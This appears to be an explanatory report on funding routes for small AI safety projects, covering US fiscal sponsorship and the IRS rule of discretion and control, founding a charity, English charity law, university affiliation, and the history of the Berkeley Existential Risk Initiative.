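# Fiscal Sponsorship and University Affiliation as Routes to Funding for AI Safety Projects

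## Why small AI safety projects need a host

A group without its own charity can receive charitable money through fiscal sponsorship or university affiliation. A fiscal sponsor is an existing charity that receives donations for the group's project, holds them and oversees the spending, usually for a percentage of the income. Under university affiliation, the project works inside or beside a university, which accepts the grant and often employs the project's staff. In both cases, the project relies on the legal status of a larger organization, its host.

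Fiscal sponsorship is common in the US well outside AI. In 2023, two American organizations that support fiscal sponsors counted more than 12,000 projects under more than 600 sponsors, according to Social Impact Commons' *What the Heck is Fiscal Sponsorship, Anyway?*. The projects had over $2.6 billion in funds, or roughly $217,000 each on average. Many groups in AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, are this size or smaller. In a $1 million round that closed in July 2026, the funding initiative grantmaking.ai had 581 applicants and gave the 33 winners about $30,000 each, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a grant-making platform.

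### A donor with nobody to pay

Suppose three researchers want to spend a year testing whether language models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. A donor offers them $100,000 but can pay only a public charity, and the three do not qualify as one under US tax law.

The group is not a legal entity, so it cannot own money, sign a contract for computing time or employ anyone. One of the three members could put the money in a personal account, but would then be personally liable for the tax and the debts. Without an employer there is no payroll, so nobody withholds income tax or arranges health cover. There is also no organisation to insure against a lawsuit or a data breach. If one of the three is a foreign national, she will usually need an employer to petition for her work visa, which the group cannot do. A careful donor will want to see accounts checked by someone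 other than the spender, and the group has none. Because the group lacks tax-exempt status, part of the $100,000 could also go to tax on business or personal income.

The donor's condition comes from how US law classifies charities. In the US, "charity" normally means an organisation that meets section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which exempts organisations with religious, educational, scientific and similar purposes from income tax. The nearest equivalent in England and Wales is an organisation with exclusively charitable purposes, usually registered with the Charity Commission.

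The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, divides 501(c)(3) organisations into public charities and private foundations. Public charities include churches, hospitals, schools, universities and organisations that raise money from many sources. The rest are private foundations. The IRS's *EO operational requirements* describes the typical private foundation as controlled by a family or small group and funded by a few sources and its investments. British law does not make this distinction. A wealthy family's grant-making trust and a local food bank are both charities, so a British donor seldom needs to ask which kind a recipient is.

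A private foundation can legally fund a team that is not a public charity, but it must look into the recipient beforehand, sign an agreement on how the team will use the money, collect reports on the spending and report the grant to the IRS. Some foundations prefer to avoid this work. Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor for AI safety projects, tells prospective clients that some grantmakers require their money to go to public charities. Ashgro benefits from this claim because it sells fiscal sponsorship, but the legal requirements do give foundations a reason to prefer public charities.

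The donor might instead be using a donor-advised fund. This is an account at a charity. The donor pays money in, the charity takes legal control of it, and the donor keeps only the privilege of advising where it goes, as the IRS explains. Charities that run such accounts prefer to pay other public charities, for much the same reasons as foundations do. Several British charities, the Charities Aid Foundation among them, offer accounts under the same name. (The IRS calls the charity that runs the account a "sponsoring organization", which has nothing to do with fiscal sponsorship.)

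A tax deduction lets a donor subtract a gift from taxable income, within limits. Under Gift Aid, the British counterpart, the charity claims 25p from the government for each pound a taxpayer gives, and donors on higher tax rates claim back a further share. Neither relief usually covers gifts made directly to foreign charities. An American who gives directly to a British charity generally gets no US deduction, so a team in London with American donors can face the same obstacle as one in California. Donors to a foundation or donor-advised fund take the deduction when they put the money in, so the limits on later grants come from the rules of the body that holds the money.

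A restricted fund is money that a charity may spend only on the purpose the donor named. The term means the same in Britain, where trustees who spend such money on something else commit a breach of trust. If a host accepted the $100,000 for the three researchers' project, it would hold the money as a restricted fund.

### Few funders, and mostly one

For most small teams, the donor would be one of a short list. By Manifund's count, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave about $409 million in 2025, roughly 72% of the $566 million or so given by all the funders in Manifund's table. The next largest, Longview Philanthropy, gave about $60 million. These numbers are rough because some money appears twice, since funders also give to one another, and because the $409 million includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Counting only Coefficient's AI fund, at $324 million,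 its share is still about 67%.

Coefficient's share may be falling. Manifund expects it to give $1 billion in 2026 out of a total of about $1.85 billion, or 54%. That total includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI grants by 1 November.

A few technology fortunes explain the pattern. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna supply most of Coefficient's money. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, created the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, funds Schmidt Sciences together with his wife, Wendy. The funders on the list are also less independent than they look, since Moskovitz joined Tallinn in funding the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and accounts for $29 million of its $63 million. Several large funders also find most of their grantees themselves and take few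 or no unsolicited proposals, so a new team often cannot simply apply.

Projects have good reason to want more than one funder. Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, argued in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) that where one funder dominates, a single programme officer's uncertain judgement can decide whether a grantee survives. He also recalls strategy meetings in which organisations asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" If that funder has a blind spot or suffers a scandal, its grantees have no other funder to turn to. The collapse of the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a failed cryptocurrency exchange, did great damage although it supplied only a small part of the funding. Lewars earns his living from advising donors and runs a small fund, which he admits is a conflict of interest. He also takes seriously the opposing argument that the more funders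 act alone, the more likely it is that one of them backs a harmful project. That concern is about the field as a whole, while a team of three with a year's money has the simpler problem of finding a second donor before the year ends.

### Five ways to take the money

The three researchers could found a charity, join a fiscal sponsor, work through a university, take personal grants or form a company.

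Personal grants are the simplest arrangement, and some AI safety funders specialise in them. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began large-scale grant-making in 2026, gives up to $20,000 for small pieces of work and, according to Manifund, decides in five days on average. Recipients then have to handle their own tax, insurance and contracts. Such grants can also cause problems for funders. When the Long-Term Future Fund, for years a main source of money for individual researchers, closed in August 2026, its outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-adjacent work.

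Forming a company would solve most of the team's practical problems, often within days. A company can hire, buy insurance, petition for visas and take investment. Coefficient now invests in some AI safety companies, although by default it gives its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it keeps no financial stake. But a company is not a charity, so the donor with $100,000 still could not pay it.

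That leaves three routes. US universities count as public charities, so the donor could pay one if an academic there agreed to take responsibility for the work. A fiscal sponsor also has the status the donor needs, and could accept the gift either by absorbing the team or by granting the money on to it. The researchers could also get that status in their own name, but that would take longer.

### Founding a charity in 2026

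To start a US charity under state law, the founders file articles of incorporation, write bylaws, appoint a board, obtain a tax number and record a meeting at which the board adopts its rules. Beaulieu (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Get 501(c)(3) Status?*, estimates that this stage takes one to four weeks. The founders then apply to the IRS for recognition under section 501(c)(3).

Form 1023-EZ, a quicker application, has a $275 fee. It is generally open only to organisations with revenue below $50,000 and assets below $250,000, according to *Form 1023 and Form 1023-EZ FAQs* by the accounting firm Wegner CPAs. A single year's grant of $100,000 is twice the revenue limit, so the team must file the full Form 1023, which has a $600 fee. Preparing the application is a larger burden than the fee. Wegner CPAs advises allowing 20 to 50 hours for the form and its attachments. Beaulieu cites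 an IRS estimate of more than 100 hours for a first-time filer, or about two and a half working weeks for one of the three researchers. Beaulieu allows four to twelve calendar weeks for preparation.

As of 26 January 2026, the IRS reported that it decided 80% of full applications within 191 days, according to *How do we acknowledge gifts when IRS hasn't recognized name change?* from Nonprofit Issues. At about that time, the IRS had assigned reviewers only to full applications received by 8 September 2025. The quick form took 22 days.

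Beaulieu estimates that the whole process takes five to nine months, but this assumes an IRS review of three to six months. With a 191-day review, the total is seven and a half to ten months. There is little reason to expect faster reviews soon. Funding cuts, staff losses and turnover have weakened the agency's ability to respond, and the past two years have been particularly harmful for tax-exempt organisations, according to *Common Tax-Exempt Organizations Issues and Opportunities to Resolve Them* (2026) on Nonprofit Law Blog, which a firm of nonprofit lawyers publishes.

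The team could ask the IRS to review its application out of turn. Under the agency's *Applying for exemption* guidance, a pending grant is a compelling reason to do so if losing the grant would harm the applicant's ability to keep operating. The IRS has discretion to refuse, and an expedited application must still go through review.

A new charity can raise money while it waits for the IRS to approve its tax exemption. If the founders file within 27 months of incorporation and the IRS approves, the exemption applies from the day the charity began, and donors can deduct gifts made since then. A friend giving $500 might accept the risk that the IRS refuses, but a donor who can fund only public charities needs to see the approval first.

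Recognition also brings a test that is a poor fit for AI safety projects. According to Nolo's *IRS Charity Classification*, the IRS presumes that a new charity is a private foundation unless it can show that it will have public support, generally at least a third of its income. Under the usual version of the test, gifts from any one private donor count as public only up to 2% of the charity's total support over five years. If the $100,000 came from a private foundation and the team raised nothing else, only $2,000 would count. A charity funded entirely by equal gifts from private donors would need at least seventeen donors to reach a third. Grants from government and other publicly supported charities count in full, some charities can qualify under a looser test with a tenth, and a new charity has its first five years to broaden its support. Even so, a team that depends on one or two wealthy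 backers may go through the process and end up as a private foundation, which this donor cannot fund.

The work continues after approval. The charity must file an annual return, even while its application is pending with the IRS, and it automatically loses its exemption if it misses three years in a row. Most states also require a charity to register separately before it asks their residents for money. Somebody must run payroll, renew the insurance and hold board meetings. Three researchers can do all this, as plenty of small charities do, but it leaves them less of the donor-funded year for research.

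### Access, price, control and exposure

A host spares the team most of this, and the arrangement has four parts to weigh. The clearest is access to funding, since this donor can pay through a host now instead of next year. The host may or may not also bring in new donors, which matters more in a field where one funder supplies around 70% of the money.

A host charges a fee, and the team must spend time on its procedures. Both should be compared with the full cost of running an independent charity, of which the $600 application is a small part.

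A fiscal sponsor has the final say on spending because it legally controls the funds, and a project may have to wait for approval of ordinary expenses, as Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) warns. The $100,000 is legally a gift to the host, though the donor may think of it as a gift to three researchers.

A project and its sponsor can each put the other at risk. When a project is legally part of its sponsor, its money is among the sponsor's assets, so the sponsor's financial troubles can affect it. A sponsor that supervises a project too loosely can lose its tax exemption, and all its other projects would then lose the tax-exempt status they joined to get.

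## Fiscal sponsorship and the rule of discretion and control

A fiscal sponsor has the final say over spending because of the tax rule that makes sponsorship possible, which US lawyers call discretion and control. The sponsor must have real power to decide how it uses donated money. Otherwise, the IRS treats the gift as though the donor had paid the project directly. A project can negotiate over how its sponsor uses this power, but sponsorship provides no tax benefit if the sponsor signs the power away.

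### What counts as fiscal sponsorship

No US statute defines fiscal sponsorship. *The Legal Value of Fiscal Sponsorship* (Geering, 2021) describes the mixture of state corporate codes, tax law and contract that applies instead, and proposes legislation to replace it. For now, the definitions come from practitioners. The National Network of Fiscal Sponsors' *Guidelines for Pre-Approved Grant Relationship Fiscal Sponsorship* describes a nonprofit that provides administrative services and oversight to people whose work furthers its mission, and takes limited legal and financial responsibility for what they do. In comprehensive sponsorship (Model A), however, the sponsor takes full responsibility. For tax purposes, the charity must receive the money as its own, spend it on work that serves its own purposes, and oversee the spending.

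People used to call fiscal sponsorship "fiscal agency", and some still do. In law an agent takes instructions from a principal, so a true fiscal agent would take orders from the project. *Fiscal Agency V. Fiscal Sponsorship* explains that tax law instead requires the charity to be in charge. In the early 1990s, criticism of fiscal agency was strong enough that some organisations considered giving it up. The new term caught on after Gregory Colvin, a San Francisco lawyer, published *Fiscal Sponsorship: 6 Ways To Do It Right* in 1993, according to Colvin and Petit in *Synopsis*. UT Law CLE's *Working Through Intermediaries* (2017), training slides for lawyers, advises against using "conduit", "pass-through" and "fiscal agent" unless that is what the parties intend to create.

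Paid back-office help is also different from fiscal sponsorship. A charity can hire another organisation to run its payroll, bookkeeping and tax returns while keeping its own tax exemption and holding all its funds in its own name. If the three researchers from the earlier example hired such a provider, they would have better accounts, but the donor still could not give them the $100,000.

Regranting is closer to sponsorship. A regranting charity raises money for its general work, then chooses who will receive some of it. In pre-approved grant sponsorship (Model C), the sponsor chooses the project first and then accepts money for it, often from a donor the project found. The money is therefore already intended for a particular project when the sponsor receives it, which raises the question of whether the gift was made to the sponsor or to the project.

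### The conduit problem

The IRS developed the rule of discretion and control in cases about foreign charities. Since 1938, individuals have been unable to deduct gifts made directly to foreign charities. A donor who wanted to support a school abroad could instead try giving to an American charity that would send the money on. In 1963 the IRS considered five versions of this plan in a revenue ruling, its published view of how the law applies to a given set of facts.

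In the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 63-252* (1963), three of the five plans failed:

- A foreign organisation had an American body set up to raise funds, pay the costs of the campaign and send the rest abroad.
- American supporters founded a charity whose charter provided that it would send its contributions to one foreign organisation at convenient intervals.
- An existing American charity agreed to raise money on a foreign organisation's behalf and told donors that the money would go there.

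In all three cases, the money was committed to go abroad before the American charity received it. The IRS reasoned that the limit to American charities would mean nothing if passing money briefly through an American account were enough to satisfy it. It called the American charity in such cases "only nominally the donee".

In the two plans that passed, the American charity had real discretion or control. One charity made foreign grants from its general funds, for purposes it had reviewed and approved, and did not raise money for particular recipients. The other had formed a foreign subsidiary for administrative convenience and controlled every part of its operations.

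The reasoning also applies when everyone is in the US. If X gives money to Y, earmarked for Z, the IRS treats it as a gift from X to Z. Charities often pass money on to others, and may do so if they are free to decide where it goes. If the donor gave a sponsor $100,000 on terms that obliged it to hand the money to the three researchers, the gift would count as one to three private individuals, and the donor would get no deduction.

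A private foundation risks excise tax rather than a lost deduction, because its founder took the deduction when the money went in. When a foundation gives to anything but a public charity, it must usually exercise expenditure responsibility, which means the advance checks, written agreement and reports described earlier. If it earmarks a grant for a team that is not a public charity, the grant counts as made directly to the team, even though a sponsor received the cheque. The foundation then owes excise tax if it skipped the checks because it believed it was paying a public charity. Chiodini and Colvin (2011), in *The Use of LLCs in Fiscal Sponsorship*, trace this to a Treasury regulation and give the same remedy as for individual donors, which is that the sponsor must have full discretion and control over the grant.

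### What the two rulings require

A charity that can never raise money for a named project would be a poor fiscal sponsor. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 66-79* (1966) dealt with this difficulty. An American charity had a name that suggested support for one foreign organisation, and its founders wanted to raise money for that organisation's specific projects, such as scientific research. The IRS allowed donors to deduct their gifts, because of how the charity operated:

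- Its board alone could make grants. The board reviewed each request, which had to state how the recipient would use the money, and only after approving it could the charity ask the public to give to that project.
- The board could refuse any request. It could also withdraw its approval later and use the money for other charitable, scientific or educational purposes.
- Recipients had to account periodically for what they spent.
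- Donors who asked could learn all the relevant facts, including the board's right to change its mind, and the charity refused any gift that had to go to the foreign organisation in any event.

The test, which the IRS took from a 1962 ruling, is whether the charity has "full control of the donated funds, and discretion as to their use". A donor may hope and expect that the money will reach a particular project, and the charity may even advertise for that project, but the charity must still be free to decide otherwise.

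The other ruling, the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 68-489* (1968), concerns the sponsor's own tax status rather than the donor's deduction. A charity had given money to organisations that were not tax-exempt. It kept its exemption because it paid only for specific projects that furthered its own purposes, retained control and discretion over the money, and kept records showing that the money was spent on charitable purposes. This ruling applies more directly to an AI safety team that operates as a company, since the foreign organisation in the 1966 ruling was itself charitable.

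Both rulings are older than the term "fiscal sponsorship", and lawyers have extended them to cover the practice. Neither sets a minimum number of reports or refusals, so a sponsor has to judge how much oversight is enough.

### Following $100,000 through each model

The legal position of the project differs sharply between the two main models. The table draws on Chiodini and Colvin's comparison.

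| | Comprehensive sponsorship (Model A) | Pre-approved grant sponsorship (Model C) |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the donor's gift? | The sponsor | The sponsor |
| Who owns the money? | The sponsor, until it spends it | The sponsor, until it grants it to the project |
| Who signs contracts with suppliers? | The sponsor | The project |
| Who employs the staff? | The sponsor | The project |
| Who is liable to outsiders? | The sponsor, for everything its employees do in their work | Mainly the project; the sponsor answers for choosing and paying it |
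| Who owns the results? | The sponsor | Usually the project |
| Who files tax returns? | The sponsor; staff file only their personal returns | The sponsor reports its grants, and the project files whatever its legal form requires |

Under Model A, the sponsor first agrees to take on the research as its own programme. The project is not a legal entity, so it cannot sign the agreement. Chiodini and Colvin suggest that the project's director or an advisory committee sign instead, so that somebody outside the sponsor can enforce the terms.

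The donor then makes the $100,000 payable to the sponsor, with a letter stating that it is for the research. The sponsor records the money as a restricted fund and takes its fee, which would be $10,000 at the 10% rate that Chiodini and Colvin give as usual. It hires the three researchers, runs their payroll and signs the contract for computing time. When the first computing bill arrives, the researchers approve it and the sponsor pays it. At the end of the year, the sponsor reports to the donor and includes the project in its own annual return.

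The sponsor spends the money on its own programme rather than passing it to a second recipient, which makes the conduit problem easier to avoid than under Model C. But the sponsor is also the researchers' employer, so if one of them accidentally published a company's confidential data, the company could sue the sponsor.

Under Model C, the researchers first need a recipient for the grant. They could form a company or a nonprofit corporation, or one of them could take the grant personally and face the tax and liability problems that a host would spare them. The recipient applies to the sponsor, whose board approves the project, and the two sign a grant agreement. The donor still pays the sponsor. After the same 10% fee, the sponsor might grant $45,000 at the start and hold the other $45,000 until it has read a report on the first six months.

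From there the researchers' own company hires them, buys insurance, signs the contract for computing time and files its own returns. If the confidential data leaked, the claim would normally be against the company, and the sponsor would be in the same position as any other charity that had made a grant.

Chiodini and Colvin recommend Model C for organisers who have already formed a nonprofit corporation and are waiting for the IRS to recognise it, and Model A for projects that have an uncertain future or don't want to run a separate organisation. A three-person project with one year of funding fits Model A better.

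Colvin's book covers four other models, which *The Models* summarises. In Model B the project belongs to the sponsor, but an independent contractor runs it. In Model D a charity with a group exemption from the IRS extends its status to affiliated organisations, which can then take tax-deductible gifts themselves. In Model L the project sits inside a limited liability company that the sponsor wholly owns, which helps shield the sponsor from the project's debts. Model F is the back-office arrangement for projects that are already charities.

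### Where the rule comes under strain

A sponsor can have the right documents and still fail because it ignores them. Adler & Colvin, the law firm where Colvin was a principal, discuss private letter ruling 201138050, from June 2011, in which the IRS refused to recognise an applicant as a charity. The applicant was a "friends of" organisation, an American body that raises money for one foreign institution, in this case a school. It had promised to investigate recipients before paying them and to monitor the spending afterwards, but it had no record of doing either. Its board never met, and outsiders could sign its cheques. A private letter ruling decides one taxpayer's case, and others cannot cite it as precedent.

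The IRS's *Determination Letter 1222069* (2012) describes a very similar case. The charity had sent more than $275,000 to a religious school abroad. Its bylaws called for two board meetings a year, but it had held none. It drew up a grant application form, but could not show that the school had ever completed one. After assuring the IRS that only board members would sign cheques from then on, it submitted more cheques signed by someone outside the board. The IRS refused the exemption because the charity could not show that it had made any decision about the money, although the school may have spent it all well.

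Adler & Colvin call the 2011 case "extremely egregious" but think Model C sponsors can drift into similar practices. If the project rents a room down the hall, the sponsor may stop asking for written reports. Donors may send cheques straight to the project because they know its name. The firm advises that cheques should always name the sponsor and that fundraising material should disclose the sponsorship. It does not think every sponsor must demand extensive reports.

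Suppose the donor's letter requires the sponsor to spend the $100,000 on one particular researcher's salary. In *Thomason v. Commissioner* (1943), which the IRS relied on in its 1963 ruling, a court refused a deduction for payments to a charity that the donor had earmarked for one individual in its care. According to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship and Donor Intent*, a sponsor cannot accept a gift that forces it to keep employing someone when this would give that person an improper private benefit, for instance when the sponsor believes the employment is against its interests.

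The donor can get most of what they want more safely with a letter that restricts the gift to the research and mentions that they expect this researcher to lead it. If she leaves, the sponsor can appoint somebody else and, in the blog's view, need not tell the donor. A foundation that wants more protection can ask for a key-person clause, which typically lets the foundation stop further payments if a named person departs. The clause limits what the funder must pay but leaves the sponsor free to choose its staff.

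In *Determination Letter 201539032* (2015), the IRS revoked a charity's exemption on the ground that it served private interests by paying families' tuition without objective criteria. The charity had told examiners that it never approved a grant for an amount different from the one requested. It had not asked recipients for written applications, and it gave the examiners no board minutes. On monitoring, it replied that the school it supported was "a serious institution". Years earlier, the IRS had suspected that the charity was a conduit but relented when the charity described its grants as fully under its own control. Because the stated ground was private interests, the case does not prove that a sponsor would lose its exemption for approving every request in full.

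A record of refusals would not be a defence either. The New Dynamics Foundation, a California body that held accounts for donors, turned down some of their requests, then approved several of them with slight revisions. Its rules required board approval for every payment, but a single director usually decided on requests below $25,000. The Court of Federal Claims denied it a tax exemption in *70 Fed. Cl. 782* (2006). The foundation had let donors spend charitable money on themselves and their families, which is far worse than lax fiscal sponsorship, but the court's method applies to both. The foundation's articles repeated the statute almost word for word, and the judge looked past them to what it did. A sponsor that screens projects carefully at the start may have few reasons to refuse anything later, but it should still be able to produce the screening notes, the approved budget and the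 reports.

Under Model C, it is normal for a project to have its own bank account, because the project is a separate recipient of the grant. But if donors pay into that account directly, the sponsor has received nothing and the donors have given to a non-charity. Under Model A, an account for the project is harmless if it belongs to the sponsor, which can see and block transactions. The researchers may spend from it as the sponsor's authorised staff. If the account belongs to the researchers, the sponsor cannot control the money in it, whatever the terms of the agreement.

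**A project abroad.** An American donor can support a team in London through an American sponsor. The deduction depends on where the charity was created, not where it spends the money, except that certain gifts by companies must be used inside the US. The sponsor can run the London work as its own programme, or its board can approve a grant to a London company under the conditions of the 1966 ruling. It cannot simply collect American donations and pass them on to the London team. EY's *IRS revokes exempt status of organization operating as foreign conduit* (2018) reports that one charity lost its exemption after it raised money in the US and sent it at intervals to a foreign organisation without keeping control over its use. The charity had also let its income benefit an insider, which contributed to the revocation.

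**Redirecting unspent money.** Suppose that six months into the study the sponsor loses confidence in the team, with $40,000 unspent. Under Model A, it may close the project and give the money to another of its programmes that it thinks would better serve the purpose of the gift. Under Model C, it must not pay another instalment to a team it believes can no longer manage the work, as Chiodini and Colvin explain. The sponsor has much less freedom to change the purpose itself. The charity in the 1966 ruling had told donors who asked that it might use their gifts for other charitable purposes. A sponsor that has accepted a restricted fund must also obey state charitable trust law and its agreements with the donor and the project. It could pay another group to finish the study, but it could not give the $40,000 to a food bank unless the donor or a court released it from the restriction.

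### A power the project would rather leave unused

The sponsor's power to redirect that $40,000 made the gift deductible, but it is also what the three researchers have most reason to fear. They may have found the donor and written the proposal, and the donor may never have heard of the sponsor until asking where to send the money. Chiodini and Colvin call the result "cognitive dissonance", which is particularly common when organisers already know the foundations that want to fund them. The sponsor looks to the people involved like a service provider that the project pays, but in law it is the project's funder.

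The sponsorship agreement can narrow the gap by requiring the sponsor to give notice before it closes the project and by letting the project move to another charity with its remaining funds. The right to move matters most when relations break down. But Nonprofit Law Blog warns that a sponsor cannot accept a gift on terms that take away its right to end the sponsorship when doing so would be in its best interest and would still let it spend the gift on the intended purpose.

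The donor cannot take over the sponsor's control of the funds either. According to the same blog, a restricted fund for a Model A project can sometimes meet the legal definition of a donor-advised fund, in which case the donor may advise but not decide. The blog also describes a conflict with state regulators, who may try to protect donors by giving them more say over a completed gift than federal tax law allows.

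A sponsor's discretion need not be visible in ordinary months. The sponsor can exercise it by approving a budget, querying an odd expense or reading a report before releasing the next instalment, though sponsors vary in how much more they do. The published failures involve charities that kept almost no records or paid for private benefits, which suggests that a sponsor that takes these routine steps runs little risk of being treated as a conduit. A project has a reason to accept some of the paperwork, because the same records would protect its donors if the IRS examined the sponsor.

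### England and Wales

English charity law reaches a similar result with fewer special rules. A charity's trustees have general control of its administration and are responsible for everything it does, including every project it hosts. A project with no legal form of its own is part of the charity, as under Model A. The trustees may also fund a separate company that is not a charity, but only for work that furthers their charity's own purposes, and they need to check that the company spent the money on that work. If the charity sends money overseas, it must take reasonable steps to ensure that the recipient uses the money for charitable purposes, or the charity can lose tax relief.

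The trustees can delegate daily decisions to a project's leader but remain responsible for them. If they knowingly let a hosted project spend charitable money outside the charity's purposes, they may have to repay it themselves.

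## What university affiliation means

A team that calls itself affiliated with a university may have all its staff on the university's payroll and all its money in university accounts, or it may have only one member with an unpaid title and library access. To find out which, a donor needs to know who employs the staff, who holds the money and who can close the project.

### Five arrangements

A research centre is usually the closest form of affiliation. The university employs the staff and holds the money in accounts under the centre's name, even if the director raised all of it. A centre has a director, a budget and often an advisory board, but it is rarely a legal entity. In that respect it resembles a project under comprehensive sponsorship (Model A). The university can merge it into a department or close it, as Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024. A current example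 is Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies AI as one of several global threats. The astrophysicist Martin Rees started it with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, according to Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026).

A professor's lab is less formal. The university employs the professor and any research staff and holds their grants, while the professor decides who joins and what they work on. The university seldom needs to close a lab, because a lab normally ends when its professor leaves. Dylan Hadfield-Menell runs one at MIT, the Algorithmic Alignment Group, which studies how people and AI systems interact. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, announced $30,000 over three years for the lab in *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Algorithmic Alignment Group*. This followed a March 2024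 grant, so the new one should last into 2027. The funder paid the money to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that buys things and hires people for university groups, rather than to MIT.

Student groups rarely employ anyone. Their organisers are volunteers or receive stipends from outside the university. A group may keep small sums in an account at the university or the students' union, but it usually needs an outside charity to hold a large grant. The university can withdraw its recognition of a group, but the group is more likely to fade when its organisers graduate.

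The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative is a university programme for students, not a club that students run, but it has kept money outside the university in the same way. It planned to show student research at its 2026 symposium, according to *2026 Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium*. Three grants for it went through BERI:

- $333,000 from Jaan Tallinn in 2021, listed in Longterm Wiki's *General Support of BERI-SERI Collaboration*;
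- $60,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, listed in Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021);
- $400,000 for a summer fellowship, announced in Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)*.

A visiting or honorary post gives a researcher a title and perhaps a desk, while somebody else pays the salary. The university holds no money for the visitor's project, and the department can end the affiliation by letting the appointment lapse. Interns at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, are visitors of this kind. BERI had a two-year grant of $1.05 million to pay for their stipends, software and computing, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*. The funder last revised the amount in May 2025.

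Finally, an independent charity can work alongside a university group, as BERI does. Such a charity has its own board, staff and bank account. The university cannot close it, but can stop university staff from working with it. A donation to the charity is not a donation to the university, even if the charity's website displays the university's name prominently.

### From proposal to spending

Suppose a professor likes the three researchers' study and the donor is willing to pay her university. The university can take the money as a sponsored research grant or as a gift, and the two follow different paths. The details vary between universities, but a sponsored grant usually goes like this:

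1. The professor writes a research plan and a budget with her department's grants staff.
2. The university's research office checks the budget, adds indirect costs (a share for buildings and administration) and submits the proposal in the university's name.
3. If the donor agrees, the research office negotiates the terms, such as what the university must deliver, when it reports and who owns the results. An authorised official signs, because the professor cannot bind the university.
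4. The finance office opens an account for the project, with a start date and an end date.
5. The professor spends within the budget. The personnel office approves the posts and the purchasing office places the orders.
6. The professor reports on the research and the finance office reports on the money. If some is left at the end date, she asks for an extension or the university returns it.

For a gift, the donor writes a letter offering $100,000 for the professor's research on how models behave under testing. The fundraising office checks that the donor wants nothing in return, except perhaps an annual account of the work. If the donor wants particular results by a set date, or rights over the results, the university will normally treat the payment as a sponsored grant. If the office accepts the gift, it puts the money in a restricted fund. The professor can then change her plans without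 asking the donor, as long as she stays within the stated purpose, and she often has no deadline. Universities also tend to take a smaller share of gifts than of grants.

The donor gives up most of the power to enforce anything. The rule against earmarking applies here too, so the letter can name a field of research but should not require the university to pay a particular person.

A gift is therefore quicker to accept, but spending it may take just as long. Once the money is in the restricted fund, the same personnel and purchasing offices handle it. If the professor wants to hire one of the three researchers, the university still has to create a post, grade it and often advertise it, even though the donor wrote only a one-page letter.

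Coefficient Giving supported the InterACT Laboratory at Berkeley through both the university and a charity, BERI. Anca Dragan leads the lab, which studies how AI agents can work with and around people. In February 2025 Coefficient Giving recommended a gift of $775,000 to the university, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*. It also recommended a grant of $59,400 to BERI for the same lab, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — InterACT Lab*. The BERI grant was about 7% of the total.

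### Why a professor has to lead

The university is the formal applicant for a sponsored grant, but individuals have to run the research and monitor the budget. Funders and universities therefore want one named academic, the principal investigator, to be responsible for the research, the staff and the spending. The university also wants to employ this person, so that it can give instructions and discipline an investigator who ignores them.

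Some funders in other fields have strict written rules about this. BR-UK, a British consortium for behavioural research, requires a principal investigator to have an employment contract that covers the whole project, so a lecturer with two years left on her contract could not lead a three-year study. In a joint British and American biology scheme, UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, makes the British project lead responsible for completing the application.

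An outside group may not be able to apply at all. UKERC, a British energy research consortium, opened recent calls to researchers at universities, research council institutes and approved independent research organisations. Charities and companies could join only as partners. Under rules like these, the three researchers could not lead an application even if they founded their own charity. They would need a professor willing to lead it, and would then work as her staff. Some American universities let senior staff who are not professors lead grants, but usually by exception.

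A visiting title such as honorary fellow may let a researcher put the university's address on a paper, but she usually cannot be the principal investigator on the university's grants because it does not employ her.

### The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative

BERI grew out of the difficulty of spending money inside a university. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, founded it in 2017 to support work on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival). He asked the Long-Term Future Fund for $50,000. The fund gave all it had, $14,838, and other donors supplied the rest. The fund's manager explained in *March 2017* (2017) that BERI would be independent of any university so that it could help several organisations and move faster than a university could.

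BERI's first large grant followed in July 2017. In its proposal, BERI (2017) asked for $403,890 over eighteen months, with $162,490 for its own core staff and $241,400 for contractors to work with CHAI, and it received the full amount. Open Philanthropy explained in *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* that it made the grant because academic institutions often find it hard to spend flexibly on technical, administrative and other support.

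BERI had already done two small jobs for CHAI by then. CHAI had arranged its first conference at short notice and outside working hours, when Berkeley's staff were unavailable, so BERI hired an event coordinator. A student, Smitha Milli, had been responsible for CHAI's website until BERI's web developer took it over. The developer usually made changes the same day, which Milli said left her more time for AI research.

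BERI also proposed hiring a machine-learning engineer to reproduce published results and prepare CHAI's software for release, as well as an illustrator and a typesetter for CHAI's papers. Young academics get little credit for such work because their careers depend on papers, but a contractor who hopes to work in industry can show it to employers. BERI planned to try people out on small projects, typically for two months, before giving them larger ones. It considered this an advantage over university research groups, which cannot try out contractors as easily.

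CHAI has remained a partner. Besides the grant for interns, the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies, gave BERI $365,000 in 2024 for its work with CHAI, according to Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which draws on tax filings.

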